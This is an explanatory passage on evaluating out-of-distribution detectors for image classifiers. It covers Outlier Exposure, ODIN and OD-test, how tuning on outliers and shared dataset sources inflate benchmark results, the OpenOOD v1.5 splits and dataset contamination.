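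The method improved detection even when Shen and colleagues froze the ImageNet network and trained only the two subspaces. The detector then missed 46.8% of outliers, and an epoch took about a tenth of the time. A developer who cannot retrain a classifier could use this version, which also leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged.

RecOE's average result on ImageNet obscures its weakness on surface textures. It missed 55.1% of them, but only 7.9% of iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. A recent variant of the Mahalanobis detector missed 5.7% of the same textures without training on any outliers. Shen and colleagues also note that they have no guarantee for unseen kinds of outliers.

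### Accuracy on ordinary and shifted images

OE only slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary test images. In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points on the three ID datasets. Some later methods lower accuracy more; DOE, which creates harder outliers by transforming the model, reduced it on ImageNet-200 from 86.4% to 79.9%.

Shifted images, such as blurred photographs of familiar classes, are a greater concern, as Li and colleagues found with CIFAR-10. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024), by Qingyang Zhang and colleagues, argues that the conflict is general. A foggy photograph of a dog and a clear photograph of an unfamiliar animal both differ from the training images, so a loss that trains the network to be unsure about the unfamiliar animal is likely to affect its output for the dog as well. Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of classifiers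 with excellent detection scores often collapsed under slight noise.

Their remedy, like Prior Networks, uses the spread of a distribution over class probabilities to indicate that an input is unfamiliar, so the probabilities do not have to be equal.

In theory, OE need not reduce accuracy, because the ideal OE prediction keeps the classes in their original order. A network with unlimited data and capacity would still classify the foggy dog correctly. But it could also reject the picture as an outlier if the auxiliary outliers include many foggy pictures.

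### Learning to tell datasets apart

Bitterwolf and colleagues found in their experiments that traces of resizing were enough to mislead an OE network. Peng and colleagues see a broader risk that whenever the ID data and the auxiliary outliers come from different datasets, the network can learn differences in style instead of differences between classes. Outliers from the web also often include pictures of ID classes. If dogs are an ID class, training the network to be unsure about a dog in the outlier dataset further encourages it to rely on style.

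The CIFAR-10 results of Shen and colleagues may be an example of this. With Tiny ImageNet as auxiliary outliers, OE missed none of the test images in iSUN or in a shrunken version of LSUN, but it missed 44.9% of those in Places365. All three datasets consist largely of scenes, so such a large difference may be due more to how researchers prepared the images than to the images' content.

Semantically coherent detection is a test designed to expose this weakness. It sorts the test images by what they show, so a dog from Tiny ImageNet counts as in-distribution for CIFAR-10. The auxiliary images are an unlabeled mixture of ID classes and other classes. In this test, OE missed 50.5% of outliers on CIFAR-10 and had an AUROC of 88.9%. An ordinary network trained by Peng and colleagues without auxiliary images did better on both measures (46.0% and 92.9%). The networks may have differed in other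 training details, and Peng and colleagues did not isolate the effect of dataset style. Still, the result shows that OE can do poorly when its outliers include ID classes and the test counts only differences in content.

Their own method, PSA, sorts the auxiliary images during training. After 30 epochs on labeled data, it compares the energy of each auxiliary image with the energies of the labeled ones. For CIFAR-10, it treats an image as in-distribution if it looks more familiar than 90% of the labeled images, and as an outlier if it looks less familiar than 70% of them. It ignores the rest. PSA then trains the network again, using its predicted classes as labels for the first group and applying the usual OE loss to the second.

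This reduced the share of outliers missed to 13.1% on CIFAR-10. The method missed 20.5% without the option to ignore uncertain images, and 29.0% without the OE loss in the second round of training, so equal probabilities were still a useful target once most of the outliers were real. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100, where it missed 60.4% of outliers, compared with 80.1% for OE. With a hundred classes, a network's energy is probably less reliable for identifying which auxiliary images belong to one of them.

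## How tuning on outliers makes test results look too good

Some networks trained on outliers seem to have learned to tell two datasets apart. Such a network can get an excellent score when the test outliers come from a dataset used in its training. The score is accurate for that dataset but may not predict how well the network handles the outliers it encounters in use.

Information about the test outliers can leak into a detector in several ways. The most direct is to tune the detector on some images from an outlier dataset and test it on the rest, as ODIN's developers did. Developers can also tune or train on a separate dataset that shares a source with the test outliers, such as the same web collection or cropping script. Information leaks most slowly when researchers try many detectors on the same few test sets and publish the one that does best, which can happen even if the method itself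 uses no outliers.

### Why a random split does not prevent leakage

Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each outlier dataset for tuning ODIN and tested on the rest. This prevents a detector from scoring well by memorizing particular images. But the tuning and test images come from the same dataset, so the tuning images still show what kind of outlier will appear in the test, including its typical subjects, sharpness and cropping. In practice, developers don't have samples of the outliers a detector will encounter in the future.

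To see what the split leaves out, let $R_Q(h)$ be the error of a detector with settings $h$ on outliers from a distribution $Q$, and let $h_Q$ be the settings that tuning on $Q$ selects. The published test measures $R_Q(h_Q)$. A user who meets outliers from another distribution $Q'$ gets the error $R_{Q'}(h_Q)$ instead. The difference has two parts:

$$R_{Q'}(h_Q) - R_Q(h_Q) = \underbrace{R_{Q'}(h_Q) - R_{Q'}(h_{Q'})}_{\text{unsuitable settings}} + \underbrace{R_{Q'}(h_{Q'}) - R_Q(h_Q)}_{\text{harder or easier outliers}}$$

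The first part can't be negative if the tuning sets are large enough, but the second can be positive or negative. A test on $Q$ alone never reveals the first part. Adding more tuning images from $Q$ doesn't reduce it, because they only make the settings fit $Q$ more closely.

In ordinary classification, researchers usually assume that $Q'$ and $Q$ are the same, so both parts are zero. Tuning then does little harm, even when researchers improperly tune on the test images themselves. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained eight kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with 30 random configurations per run. They compared the configuration that did best on validation images with the one that did best on the test images. Choosing on the test images raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points and did not change the ranking of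 the networks. In almost half of the runs, the same configuration did best on both sets.

### ODIN tuned on one dataset and tested on another

In an appendix, Liang and colleagues measured the effect of unsuitable settings. They tuned ODIN separately on 1,000 images from each of seven outlier datasets, two of which were noise, and tested each resulting detector on 9,000 images from every dataset. The table gives the share of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of ID images, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the ODIN columns, the first figure comes from tuning on images from the test dataset itself, and the second from tuning on whichever of the other six datasets gave the worst result.

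| Test outliers | DenseNet, MSP | DenseNet, ODIN | Wide ResNet, MSP | Wide ResNet, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% → 6.6% | 38.9% | 23.4% → 27.1% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 7.5% → 14.9% | 45.6% | 25.5% → 32.9% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% → 13.8% | 35.0% | 21.8% → 31.3% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 33.6% | 4.8% → 10.4% | 35.0% | 17.6% → 25.6% |
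| iSUN scenes | 37.2% | 6.3% → 12.6% | 40.6% | 21.3% → 28.9% |

Cropped LSUN was the worst tuning set for each of the other four datasets. Suppose a developer tunes the DenseNet detector on cropped LSUN and measures an error of 8.1% on other images from that dataset. With the same settings, the error on resized TinyImageNet is 14.9%, a rise of 6.8 percentage points. Suitable settings would give an error of 7.5% on TinyImageNet, so the unsuitable settings add 7.4 points, and the slightly easier outliers take off 0.6. The inflation is many times larger than in the CIFAR-10 classification experiment, although the detector was never tested on an image used for tuning.

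Liang and colleagues nevertheless write that the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant". The DenseNet results partly support this. Every tuning set except cropped LSUN gave the same 7.5% error on resized TinyImageNet, and cropped LSUN gave 14.9%, still far better than the untuned MSP detector's 40.7%. Averaged over the five datasets in the table, the worst tuning set still preserves about four fifths of ODIN's improvement on this network.

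However, the six matching results of 7.5% are weaker evidence than they seem, because tuning on each of the six sets gave the same temperature and perturbation size. The DenseNet experiment therefore compares only two versions of the detector, and the second had twice the error. On the Wide ResNet, where the selected perturbation sizes varied more, tuning on the worst set preserves less than three fifths of the improvement. A developer who tunes that network on resized TinyImageNet and then encounters cropped LSUN gains very little from ODIN (31.3%, against 35.0% with MSP).

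The experiment also covers only CIFAR-10, for which the best settings were unusually similar across outlier datasets. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the best perturbation size ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038, and the best temperature was 1 for noise but 1,000 for photographs. The settings differed even more when they trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as near outliers. The best temperature for these outliers was 1, and the best perturbation size was 0.0002, a tenth of the best size for cropped TinyImageNet. The choice of tuning outliers therefore seems fairly unimportant for some networks and far outliers, but not in general.

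### OD-test

Shafaei and colleagues made this kind of cross-check the standard procedure in their OD-test. The conventional experiment uses two datasets, one of ID data and one of outliers. OD-test uses a third dataset, so that the outliers used to choose the detector differ from those used to test it. It works as follows:

1. Train the method on ID training images. This produces a family of possible detectors, such as an MSP detector with every possible threshold.
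2. Take one outlier dataset and choose the detector in the family that best separates it from held-out ID images.
3. Test this detector on new ID images and on each of the remaining outlier datasets in turn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with every outlier dataset as the tuning set, and average the accuracies.

Each test gives ID images and outliers equal weight, so random guessing is 50% accurate. The detector must keep the threshold from step 2, which makes OD-test stricter than comparing detectors by AUROC.

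The experiments used six ID datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to 96-by-96-pixel photographs. Outliers came from the same datasets, a collection of printed letters, and two kinds of noise. After excluding incompatible combinations, Shafaei and colleagues had 46 pairs of datasets for conventional tests and 308 triplets for OD-test. These counts are consistent with four ID datasets having eight usable outlier datasets each and two having seven each, which gives 4 × 8 + 2 × 7 = 46 pairs. Any two different outlier datasets can fill the two roles in a triplet, so there are 4 × 8 × 7 + 2 × 7 × 6 = 308 triplets.

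The clearest failure was a neural network trained directly to separate the ID images from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect at distinguishing new images from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy on a third dataset was 68%. The result was the same for both architectures tested. For instance, a network can learn to distinguish photographs of animals from printed letters by detecting white backgrounds, but this doesn't help it identify a photograph of a car as an outlier.

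In general, conventional tests overestimated the methods with the most freedom to fit the tuning outliers. ODIN, which has two settings and a threshold to tune, did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was below 80%. MSP and ODIN both worked better on average with VGG, an older architecture, than with a ResNet, even though the ResNets were better image classifiers.

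Some of the drop comes from averaging. OD-test weights every tuning set equally, including noise used to tune a detector for photographs, and a sensible developer would often choose a better one. The 68% also applies to a network trained on a single outlier dataset. Shafaei and colleagues did not test Outlier Exposure, which uses a far more varied collection, as they recommend for tuning.

OD-test also allows the tuning and test outliers to come from the same source. With handwritten digits as ID data, CIFAR-10 can be the tuning set and CIFAR-100 the test set, although both were drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images.

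### When the tuning set reverses the ranking

The drop in accuracy in OD-test could come from a badly placed threshold or from a score that no longer ranks outliers below ID images. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) reports a similar experiment using AUROC, which rules out the first explanation because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The table gives the results with house numbers as test outliers. For ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, the first figure comes from tuning on house numbers, and the second is the average after tuning on each of the other outlier datasets.

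| Network and ID data | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 95.1% → 89.8% | 98.9% → 82.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.4% | 91.6% → 80.2% | 96.5% → 68.9% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.3% → 90.5% | 99.3% → 98.6% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 93.5% → 83.1% | 98.0% → 86.7% |

On both DenseNets, the Mahalanobis detector goes from the best of the three to the worst. A developer who relied on the conventional test would have chosen it over the MSP detector, which needs no tuning and would have worked better. On the Wide ResNets, the Mahalanobis detector stays first, so leakage doesn't always change which detector looks best. Its layer weights may be why the wrong tuning set can reduce its performance more than ODIN's.

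Techapanurak and colleagues were proposing a rival detector without such settings, and their averages include tuning sets as simple as noise and handwritten digits. But it isn't obvious in advance which tuning sets to avoid. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise was among the best tuning sets for detecting resized TinyImageNet, while handwritten digits and printed letters were the best for detecting pictures of clothing.

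### A black frame shared by two datasets

Techapanurak and colleagues also found that images in two supposedly separate test sets have the same black frame, two pixels wide. These sets are the cropped TinyImageNet and cropped LSUN images that ODIN's developers distributed and many later studies used. A developer could tune a detector on one set, test it on the other, and believe that it had generalized to new outliers when it had only detected the frame.

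Removing the frame made the outliers harder to detect. With ODIN on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC fell from 94.5% to 88.5% on cropped TinyImageNet and from 94.7% to 87.9% on cropped LSUN. These detectors had been tuned on the dataset used in the test. The frame also helped the MSP detector by about four percentage points on each dataset, so it inflated results even without tuning.

The frame could also make a detector worse at catching other outliers. The table's 82.9% for the Mahalanobis detector on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 comes from tuning sets without the frame. When the researchers used the original framed images instead, which changed only two of the eleven tuning sets, the average fell to 72.2%. If the results for the other nine stayed the same, the average for those two must have fallen by about 59 percentage points. Presumably the detector had learned to rely on layers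 that respond to the frame, which the house-number images don't have.

### Repeated use of the same test sets

Even if nobody tunes on the test outliers, researchers can adapt to them by revising their methods after seeing the results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this can easily lead to overfitting the test set, and they designed an algorithm that provably prevents such overfitting over many adaptive evaluations.

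In ordinary image classification, reusing test sets has inflated results less than theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that follow the original collection process as closely as possible. Classifiers were less accurate on the new images, but those that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers one explanation, which is that classifiers for the same dataset make similar predictions. Testing many of them therefore gives researchers fewer chances to exploit chance patterns in the test set than the number of classifiers suggests.

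This evidence is less reassuring for outlier detection, because the new test sets imitated the old ones, whereas a new set of outliers may look completely different. Suppose 20 detectors are equally good over all possible outliers, but their scores on any one dataset vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Their average scores over five datasets will then have a standard deviation of 5/√5, or about 2.2 points. The best of the 20 will typically look about 4 points better than average, and its lead will disappear on new datasets. Reducing this false lead requires testing on more datasets, not just on more images from the same five.

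Detector performance varies a great deal between datasets. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID and outlier datasets, using the same architecture and no outliers for tuning. The Mahalanobis detector had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 pairs and a lower one on 4. With a tenth of the ID training data, it beat ODIN on only 3 pairs. A researcher who tests on four or five pairs could therefore find support for either detector.

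Which detector is better depends on where the outliers are, so even a careful experiment can't find one that is best for all outliers. Two sets of points in a plane illustrate this. When the outliers lay far from both the ID points and the boundary between the classes, a distance-based detector was perfect, while MSP gave every outlier a higher confidence score than every ID point. When the outliers lay close to the class boundary, with a few stray ID points nearby, MSP was perfect and the distance-based detector had an AUROC of only 32.5%.

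Tuning on outliers also changed how detectors compared with each other. Tajwar and colleagues tested their own detector, which measures the average distance to a sample of training images from each class. ODIN beat it on 4 of the 16 pairs with fixed settings and on 8 after tuning on outliers. In the classification experiments of Fregonara and colleagues, the networks within each comparison had the same settings to tune, so they all gained similar amounts. But outlier detectors have different numbers of settings, so some gain more from tuning than others.

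### Shared sources in the Outlier Exposure experiments

Outlier Exposure avoids the most direct kind of leakage, since Hendrycks and colleagues did not tune it on the test outliers. They removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images, and they removed ImageNet-1K, the standard set of a thousand classes, from ImageNet-22K. The method's definition requires the auxiliary and test outliers to be disjoint, although *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) incorrectly states that the original method explicitly permits partial overlap.

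Still, some of the test outliers came from the same source as the auxiliary ones, 80 Million Tiny Images. This collection consists of image search results for about 75,000 terms, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) notes that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no images or classes but both come from this collection. Outlier Exposure therefore probably trained CIFAR-10 networks on other pictures of many CIFAR-100 classes, prepared in the same way, before they were tested on CIFAR-100.

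The Tiny ImageNet experiment is similar. Its ID data came from 200 ImageNet classes, one of its test sets came from the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K, and the auxiliary outliers came from the roughly 21,000 remaining classes of ImageNet-22K. The three groups share no classes, but the auxiliary outliers cover so many that some are likely to be closely related to the test classes.

This is arguably leakage. Removing the test images prevents memorization but, like a random split, still reveals what the test outliers will look like. The time-series study warns that a model can learn the characteristics of the test datasets from overlapping outliers, which inflates AUROC and makes results hard to compare between studies. It therefore trains on far outliers when it tests on near ones, and vice versa. Li and colleagues add that the features needed to separate ID data from one outlier dataset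 often don't work for another. An ideal Outlier Exposure network is least confident where auxiliary outliers are common compared with ID data, and test outliers from the same collection are likely to lie there. On this view, the drop in FPR95 from 67.3% to 11.6% on the unused ImageNet classes shows only how well the method works when the developer already has pictures much like the future outliers.

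The opposite argument is that the auxiliary images are legitimate prior knowledge. Anyone building a classifier for everyday photographs can download a large collection of web images before releasing it, and many of the unfamiliar inputs it later receives will also be everyday photographs. Excluding everything that resembles the auxiliary images from the test would ignore knowledge the developer really has. Search engine results for 75,000 terms must also include many rooms, landscapes and textures, so hardly any test set of photographs would be completely new.

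It is more useful to ask whether a developer would have the same information in real use. A developer would clearly not have ODIN's 1,000 images from the test dataset, but one building a photo-sharing service would have a general web collection. The ImageNet experiment would be misleading for a system that must recognize unknown skin conditions, because no collection of 21,000 related conditions exists to train on.

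The published results let readers check how much the average scores depend on the shared sources. The table gives the MSP detector's FPR95 (here the share of ID images wrongly flagged) before and after Outlier Exposure, first for all eight test sets and then without the one that shares a named source with the auxiliary outliers.

| ID dataset | Test set with a shared source | All test sets | Without that test set |
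|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.9% → 9.5% | 33.7% → 6.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 62.7% → 38.5% | 62.4% → 35.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 66.3% → 14.0% | 66.1% → 14.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-1K | 63.5% → 28.2% | 60.2% → 22.9% |

Leaving out these test sets barely changes the Tiny ImageNet average and improves the other three. The shared source did not make the outliers easy to detect. The CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved at detecting CIFAR-10 images, and the scene classifier wrongly flagged 65.3% of its in-distribution images when set to catch 95% of the ImageNet-1K outliers, even though it had trained on thousands of other ImageNet classes.

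Given these figures, shared sources are unlikely to explain the method's large average improvements. Measuring how well it would have done on the same test sets with auxiliary outliers from an unrelated source would require training new networks. The missing comparison matters most for the result on the unused ImageNet classes.

The choice of auxiliary dataset could also have leaked information. Hendrycks and colleagues tried more than one candidate early in their experiments, including the noisy images that did not work. If they judged the candidates by their results on the test outliers, they used information from the test to make their choice, even though they never trained on a test image.

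## How benchmarks separate tuning data from test data

A shared benchmark can prevent some kinds of leakage by fixing in advance which images researchers may use for training, tuning and testing. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues require that the test outliers share no classes with the auxiliary outliers or the OOD tuning set. The previous version lacked this rule, and some of its auxiliary outliers belonged to the same classes as the test outliers, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

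### The OpenOOD v1.5 splits

| ID dataset | OOD tuning set | Auxiliary outliers | Near test outliers | Far test outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images | TIN-597 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | Same | Same | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Same |
| ImageNet-200 | 1,763 OpenImage-O images | ImageNet-800 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
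| ImageNet-1K | Same | None | Same | Same |

Zhang and colleagues built TIN-597 by taking the 800 ImageNet classes outside Tiny ImageNet and removing 203 related to CIFAR classes. ImageNet-800 consists of the ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-200. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K, and OpenImage-O consists of photographs from Open Images, another large collection. ImageNet-1K has no auxiliary outliers because Zhang and colleagues had trouble finding images that don't overlap with the test outliers.

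The benchmark also reserves ID images for tuning, 1,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 5,000 for ImageNet-1K. For post-hoc detectors, the software tries each candidate setting on the two tuning sets and keeps the one with the highest AUROC. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that showed CIFAR classes. They excluded the resized datasets used in the ODIN experiments because resizing had left obvious traces in the images.

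### What separating the classes does not prevent

The 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images used for tuning come from 20 classes that are not in the test set, so a detector can't gain from settings that happen to suit one kind of object in the test set. But the tuning and test images still share a source, as they did in ODIN's random split. Checking for shared classes would not have revealed the black frame in ODIN's cropped datasets, because the frame was unrelated to what the images showed.

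Half of the near score for CIFAR comes from Tiny ImageNet, and a third of the far score for ImageNet comes from OpenImage-O. The other test sets come from different sources than the tuning data and give a better idea of how well the settings transfer, but the averages combine both kinds of result.

The auxiliary outliers have a similar problem. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet share no classes, but both come from ImageNet, so a CIFAR network trained with OE on TIN-597 has already seen many pictures like those in Tiny ImageNet. On ImageNet-200, the auxiliary outliers come from the same source as the ID data, which helps by making it harder for the network to separate the two by irrelevant differences in style. However, SSB-hard comes from the larger collection that includes both the outliers and the ID data.

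### How Outlier Exposure scores on OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks. The table gives AUROC averaged over three runs, and the third column shows the best post-hoc detector in each row.

| ID data and test outliers | MSP | Best post-hoc detector | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.0% | 90.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.7% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.3% | 81.1% | 88.3% |
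| CIFAR-100, far | 77.8% | 82.9% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.3% | 83.7% | 84.8% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 90.1% | 93.9% | 89.0% |

OE beat every post-hoc detector on near outliers, but on far outliers it did so only for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet-200, it detected far outliers slightly worse than MSP did on the same architecture with ordinary training. The comparison somewhat favors post-hoc detectors, because a different one won in each of the six rows, and a developer would have to choose one before seeing the results.

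The largest gain, on near outliers for CIFAR-100, is probably due in large part to TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet sharing a source. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the similarity between these datasets, and conclude that training on outliers helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training outliers. The score of 88.3% is an average over Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and could result from 97.6% on the first and 79.0% on the second, for example. In the original OE experiments, the CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

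Training with outliers does not guarantee good results. MCD trains several classifiers on top of one network to disagree about outliers, and UDG uses clustering to find outliers in a mixed collection. On near outliers, both did worse than OE for all three ID datasets, and UDG's AUROC on ImageNet-200 was 74.3%, well below MSP. Some methods that train only on ID data beat OE on far outliers. LogitNorm, which fixes the length of the logit vector during training, reached an AUROC of 96.7% for CIFAR-10.

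OpenOOD's leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers six benchmarks, but its latest news item is from June 2023. More recent comparisons appear in individual papers. *BootOOD* (2025) reports slightly lower OE scores on CIFAR-10, 94.1% for near-OOD data and 95.7% for far-OOD data. In the 2026 comparison by Wan and colleagues, the OE scores for both CIFAR datasets match the 2023 scores to the second decimal place, so they probably come from the same runs.

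That comparison also includes a network with an extra outlier class, which detected far outliers better than OE for all three ID datasets (for example, 83.7% against 81.4% on CIFAR-100). Methods trained on outliers still do poorly on far outliers for ImageNet-200. The best of them reached 89.8%, while T2FNorm, which trains only on ID data, reached 93.4%.

Results on individual datasets suggest that a shared source does not always help. In *RankOOD* (2025), OE lowered FPR95 for ImageNet-200 from 43.7% to 39.9% on NINCO but only from 66.0% to 64.7% on SSB-hard, although only SSB-hard is drawn entirely from the larger ImageNet collection.

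### A stricter rule for time series

*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a benchmark that separates whole groups of datasets instead of classes. It uses 158 datasets of measurements over time, such as heart recordings, body movements and sound. Each serves as ID data in turn, with datasets of the same type as near outliers and all others as far outliers. If a network is tested on near outliers, the only outliers it may train on are far ones, and vice versa, so testing on both requires two networks.

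The rule makes the amount of auxiliary data uneven, because there are usually far fewer near datasets than far ones.

The table gives the share of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of ID examples. UCR recordings have a single channel, and UEA recordings have several. HyperTF, the paper's own method, learns from both the signal and its frequencies and detects outliers with a variant of the Mahalanobis distance.

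| Method | UCR, near | UCR, far | UEA, near | UEA, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure with MSP | 72.6% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 69.3% |
| HyperTF without auxiliary outliers | 12.9% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| HyperTF with auxiliary outliers | 12.6% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 4.2% |

On near outliers, OE did worse than an ordinary network with MSP, which missed 67.0% on UCR and 62.5% on UEA. Much of the failure seems to come from the score, since the Mahalanobis detector missed only 15.8% and 18.2% with ordinary training. The auxiliary outliers worked better with HyperTF, but they improved its results only slightly and worsened them on far UEA outliers, where the training outliers came from the smaller near group.

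These results do not show how much the strict rule itself lowers performance, because the paper does not repeat the experiment with a looser one. The rule is also pessimistic for a developer who has a rough idea of what outliers to expect. However, it tests whether a method can generalize from one type of outlier to another, which OpenOOD's rule does not require.

Separating the groups does not ensure that the test outliers are out-of-distribution. The benchmark treats every dataset other than the ID dataset as outliers, and its list includes both FreezerRegularTrain and FreezerSmallTrain. These two have the same number of classes, recording length and test-set size, and appear to be the same task with training sets of different sizes. Two other pairs have the same pattern. If one member of a pair is the ID dataset, a good detector should classify the other as ID too, but the benchmark would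 count this as an error. The effect on averages over 158 datasets is probably small.

### Trained classes among the test outliers

The same problem is much more serious for ImageNet. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several common outlier datasets and counted how many showed an object from an ImageNet-1K class.

| Outlier dataset | Images showing an ImageNet-1K class |
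|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

ID objects can contaminate an outlier dataset in two ways. In categorical contamination, a whole outlier class belongs to an ID class, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In incidental contamination, the outlier class does not belong to an ID class, but the image also shows an ID object, such as a plate in an image labeled "table knife". Comparing class names can reveal only categorical contamination.

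Contamination makes detectors look worse than they are, and it can hurt good ones most. Let $p$ be the share of contaminated images, $f$ the share of real outliers that the detector misses, and $a$ the share of contaminated images that it accepts as in-distribution. The measured error is then

$$\text{measured FPR95} = (1-p)\,f + p\,a$$

Suppose half of the images are contaminated and two detectors each miss 20% of the real outliers. The first recognizes the ID object in 90% of the contaminated images, and the second in 50%. Their measured errors are 55% and 35%, so the detector that recognizes ID objects better looks 20 percentage points worse.

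Bitterwolf and colleagues measured this effect on a vision transformer, a more recent type of image classifier. Removing the contaminated images from the Species sample lowered FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points with MSP and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis detector, so the contamination had made the Mahalanobis detector's advantage look smaller than it was.

They then built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves and discarded any that were unclear. The Mahalanobis detector on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K performed best on average, although it often did worse on other networks. Even with that transformer, it missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels.

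NINCO also comes with 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black ones that a broken camera might produce. Bitterwolf and colleagues treat each set as a test, which a detector fails if it misses more than 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis detector failed several of these tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, so good results on photographs don't guarantee good results on much simpler inputs.

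OpenOOD includes NINCO but gives SSB-hard equal weight in the near-OOD score. The contamination also matters for ImageNet-200, which uses the other 800 ImageNet classes as auxiliary outliers. If the ImageNet objects in SSB-hard are spread evenly over the thousand classes, about a third of SSB-hard images show one of those 800 classes. The official class lists would not reveal this overlap between training and test outliers.

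### A test for trained classes in the detector's reference data

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, studied a different mistake, in which the supposed outliers belong to a class that the detector learned as normal. Many detectors, including Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor detectors, compare inputs with a reference set of ID examples. One such detector had an AUROC of only 32.6% on a collection of scanned documents. The supposed outliers were memos, but the network's training data and the detector's reference set also contained memos. After Balachandran removed them from both and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 91.1%.

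The proposed test for this leak, a "leakage fingerprint", requires no retraining of the network. It has two conditions:

- A simple classifier trained on labeled features from both groups separates them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 95%.
- The better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor detectors, which see only ID examples, has an AUROC below 65%.

A classifier with labels can usually separate a trained class easily, because the network has learned to distinguish it from the other classes. But the class is hard to detect as out-of-distribution when the detector's reference set includes it, because it matches the reference data. A new class that is hard to detect is often hard to separate even with labels, because the network has never learned to tell it apart.

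Balachandran validated the test on four networks, two architectures each trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The test found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and passed 31 of 32 clean cases. Twenty of the clean cases used the same networks and classes as the leaks but left the supposed outliers out of the reference set. This change alone raised the better detector's AUROC from 25–78% to 81–100%, which is strong evidence that the reference set caused the failure.

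Both missed leaks involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat". The false alarm occurred for a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, which is a clean but very hard pair. The 52 cases share only four networks, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 70% to 97% for finding leaks and 84% to 99% for passing clean cases.

Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard combinations of a network and an outlier dataset. The only one it flagged was the CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 images, which it had flagged before and which Balachandran judged to be a hard pair, not a leak. This result provides little evidence about errors in published papers, because Balachandran trained the networks and built the reference sets from ID data alone. This kind of leak could not have occurred, so the audit mainly measured false alarms. Half of the 24 combinations had also been among the clean cases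 in the validation.

The fingerprint does not reliably detect contaminated test sets either. It did not flag STL-10, one of the audited outlier datasets for CIFAR-10, even though the two share nine of their ten classes and most STL-10 images are therefore in-distribution by the class-based definition. When Balachandran used the network's ordinary features, as recommended, the fingerprint flagged the original document leak in only two of five runs. A developer who suspects a leak should therefore remove the suspected class from the reference set and see whether detection improves, which was a more reliable check in the controlled experiments.

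### What a paper should report about its tuning

For every outlier dataset, readers need to know whether it served for training, tuning or testing, where its images came from and how the researchers prepared them. Stating that the classes don't overlap is not enough, as Tiny ImageNet and TIN-597 show. Researchers should also list the settings they tried and the ones they chose, for the competing detectors as well as their own. If they tried several auxiliary datasets, they should say which data they used to choose between them.

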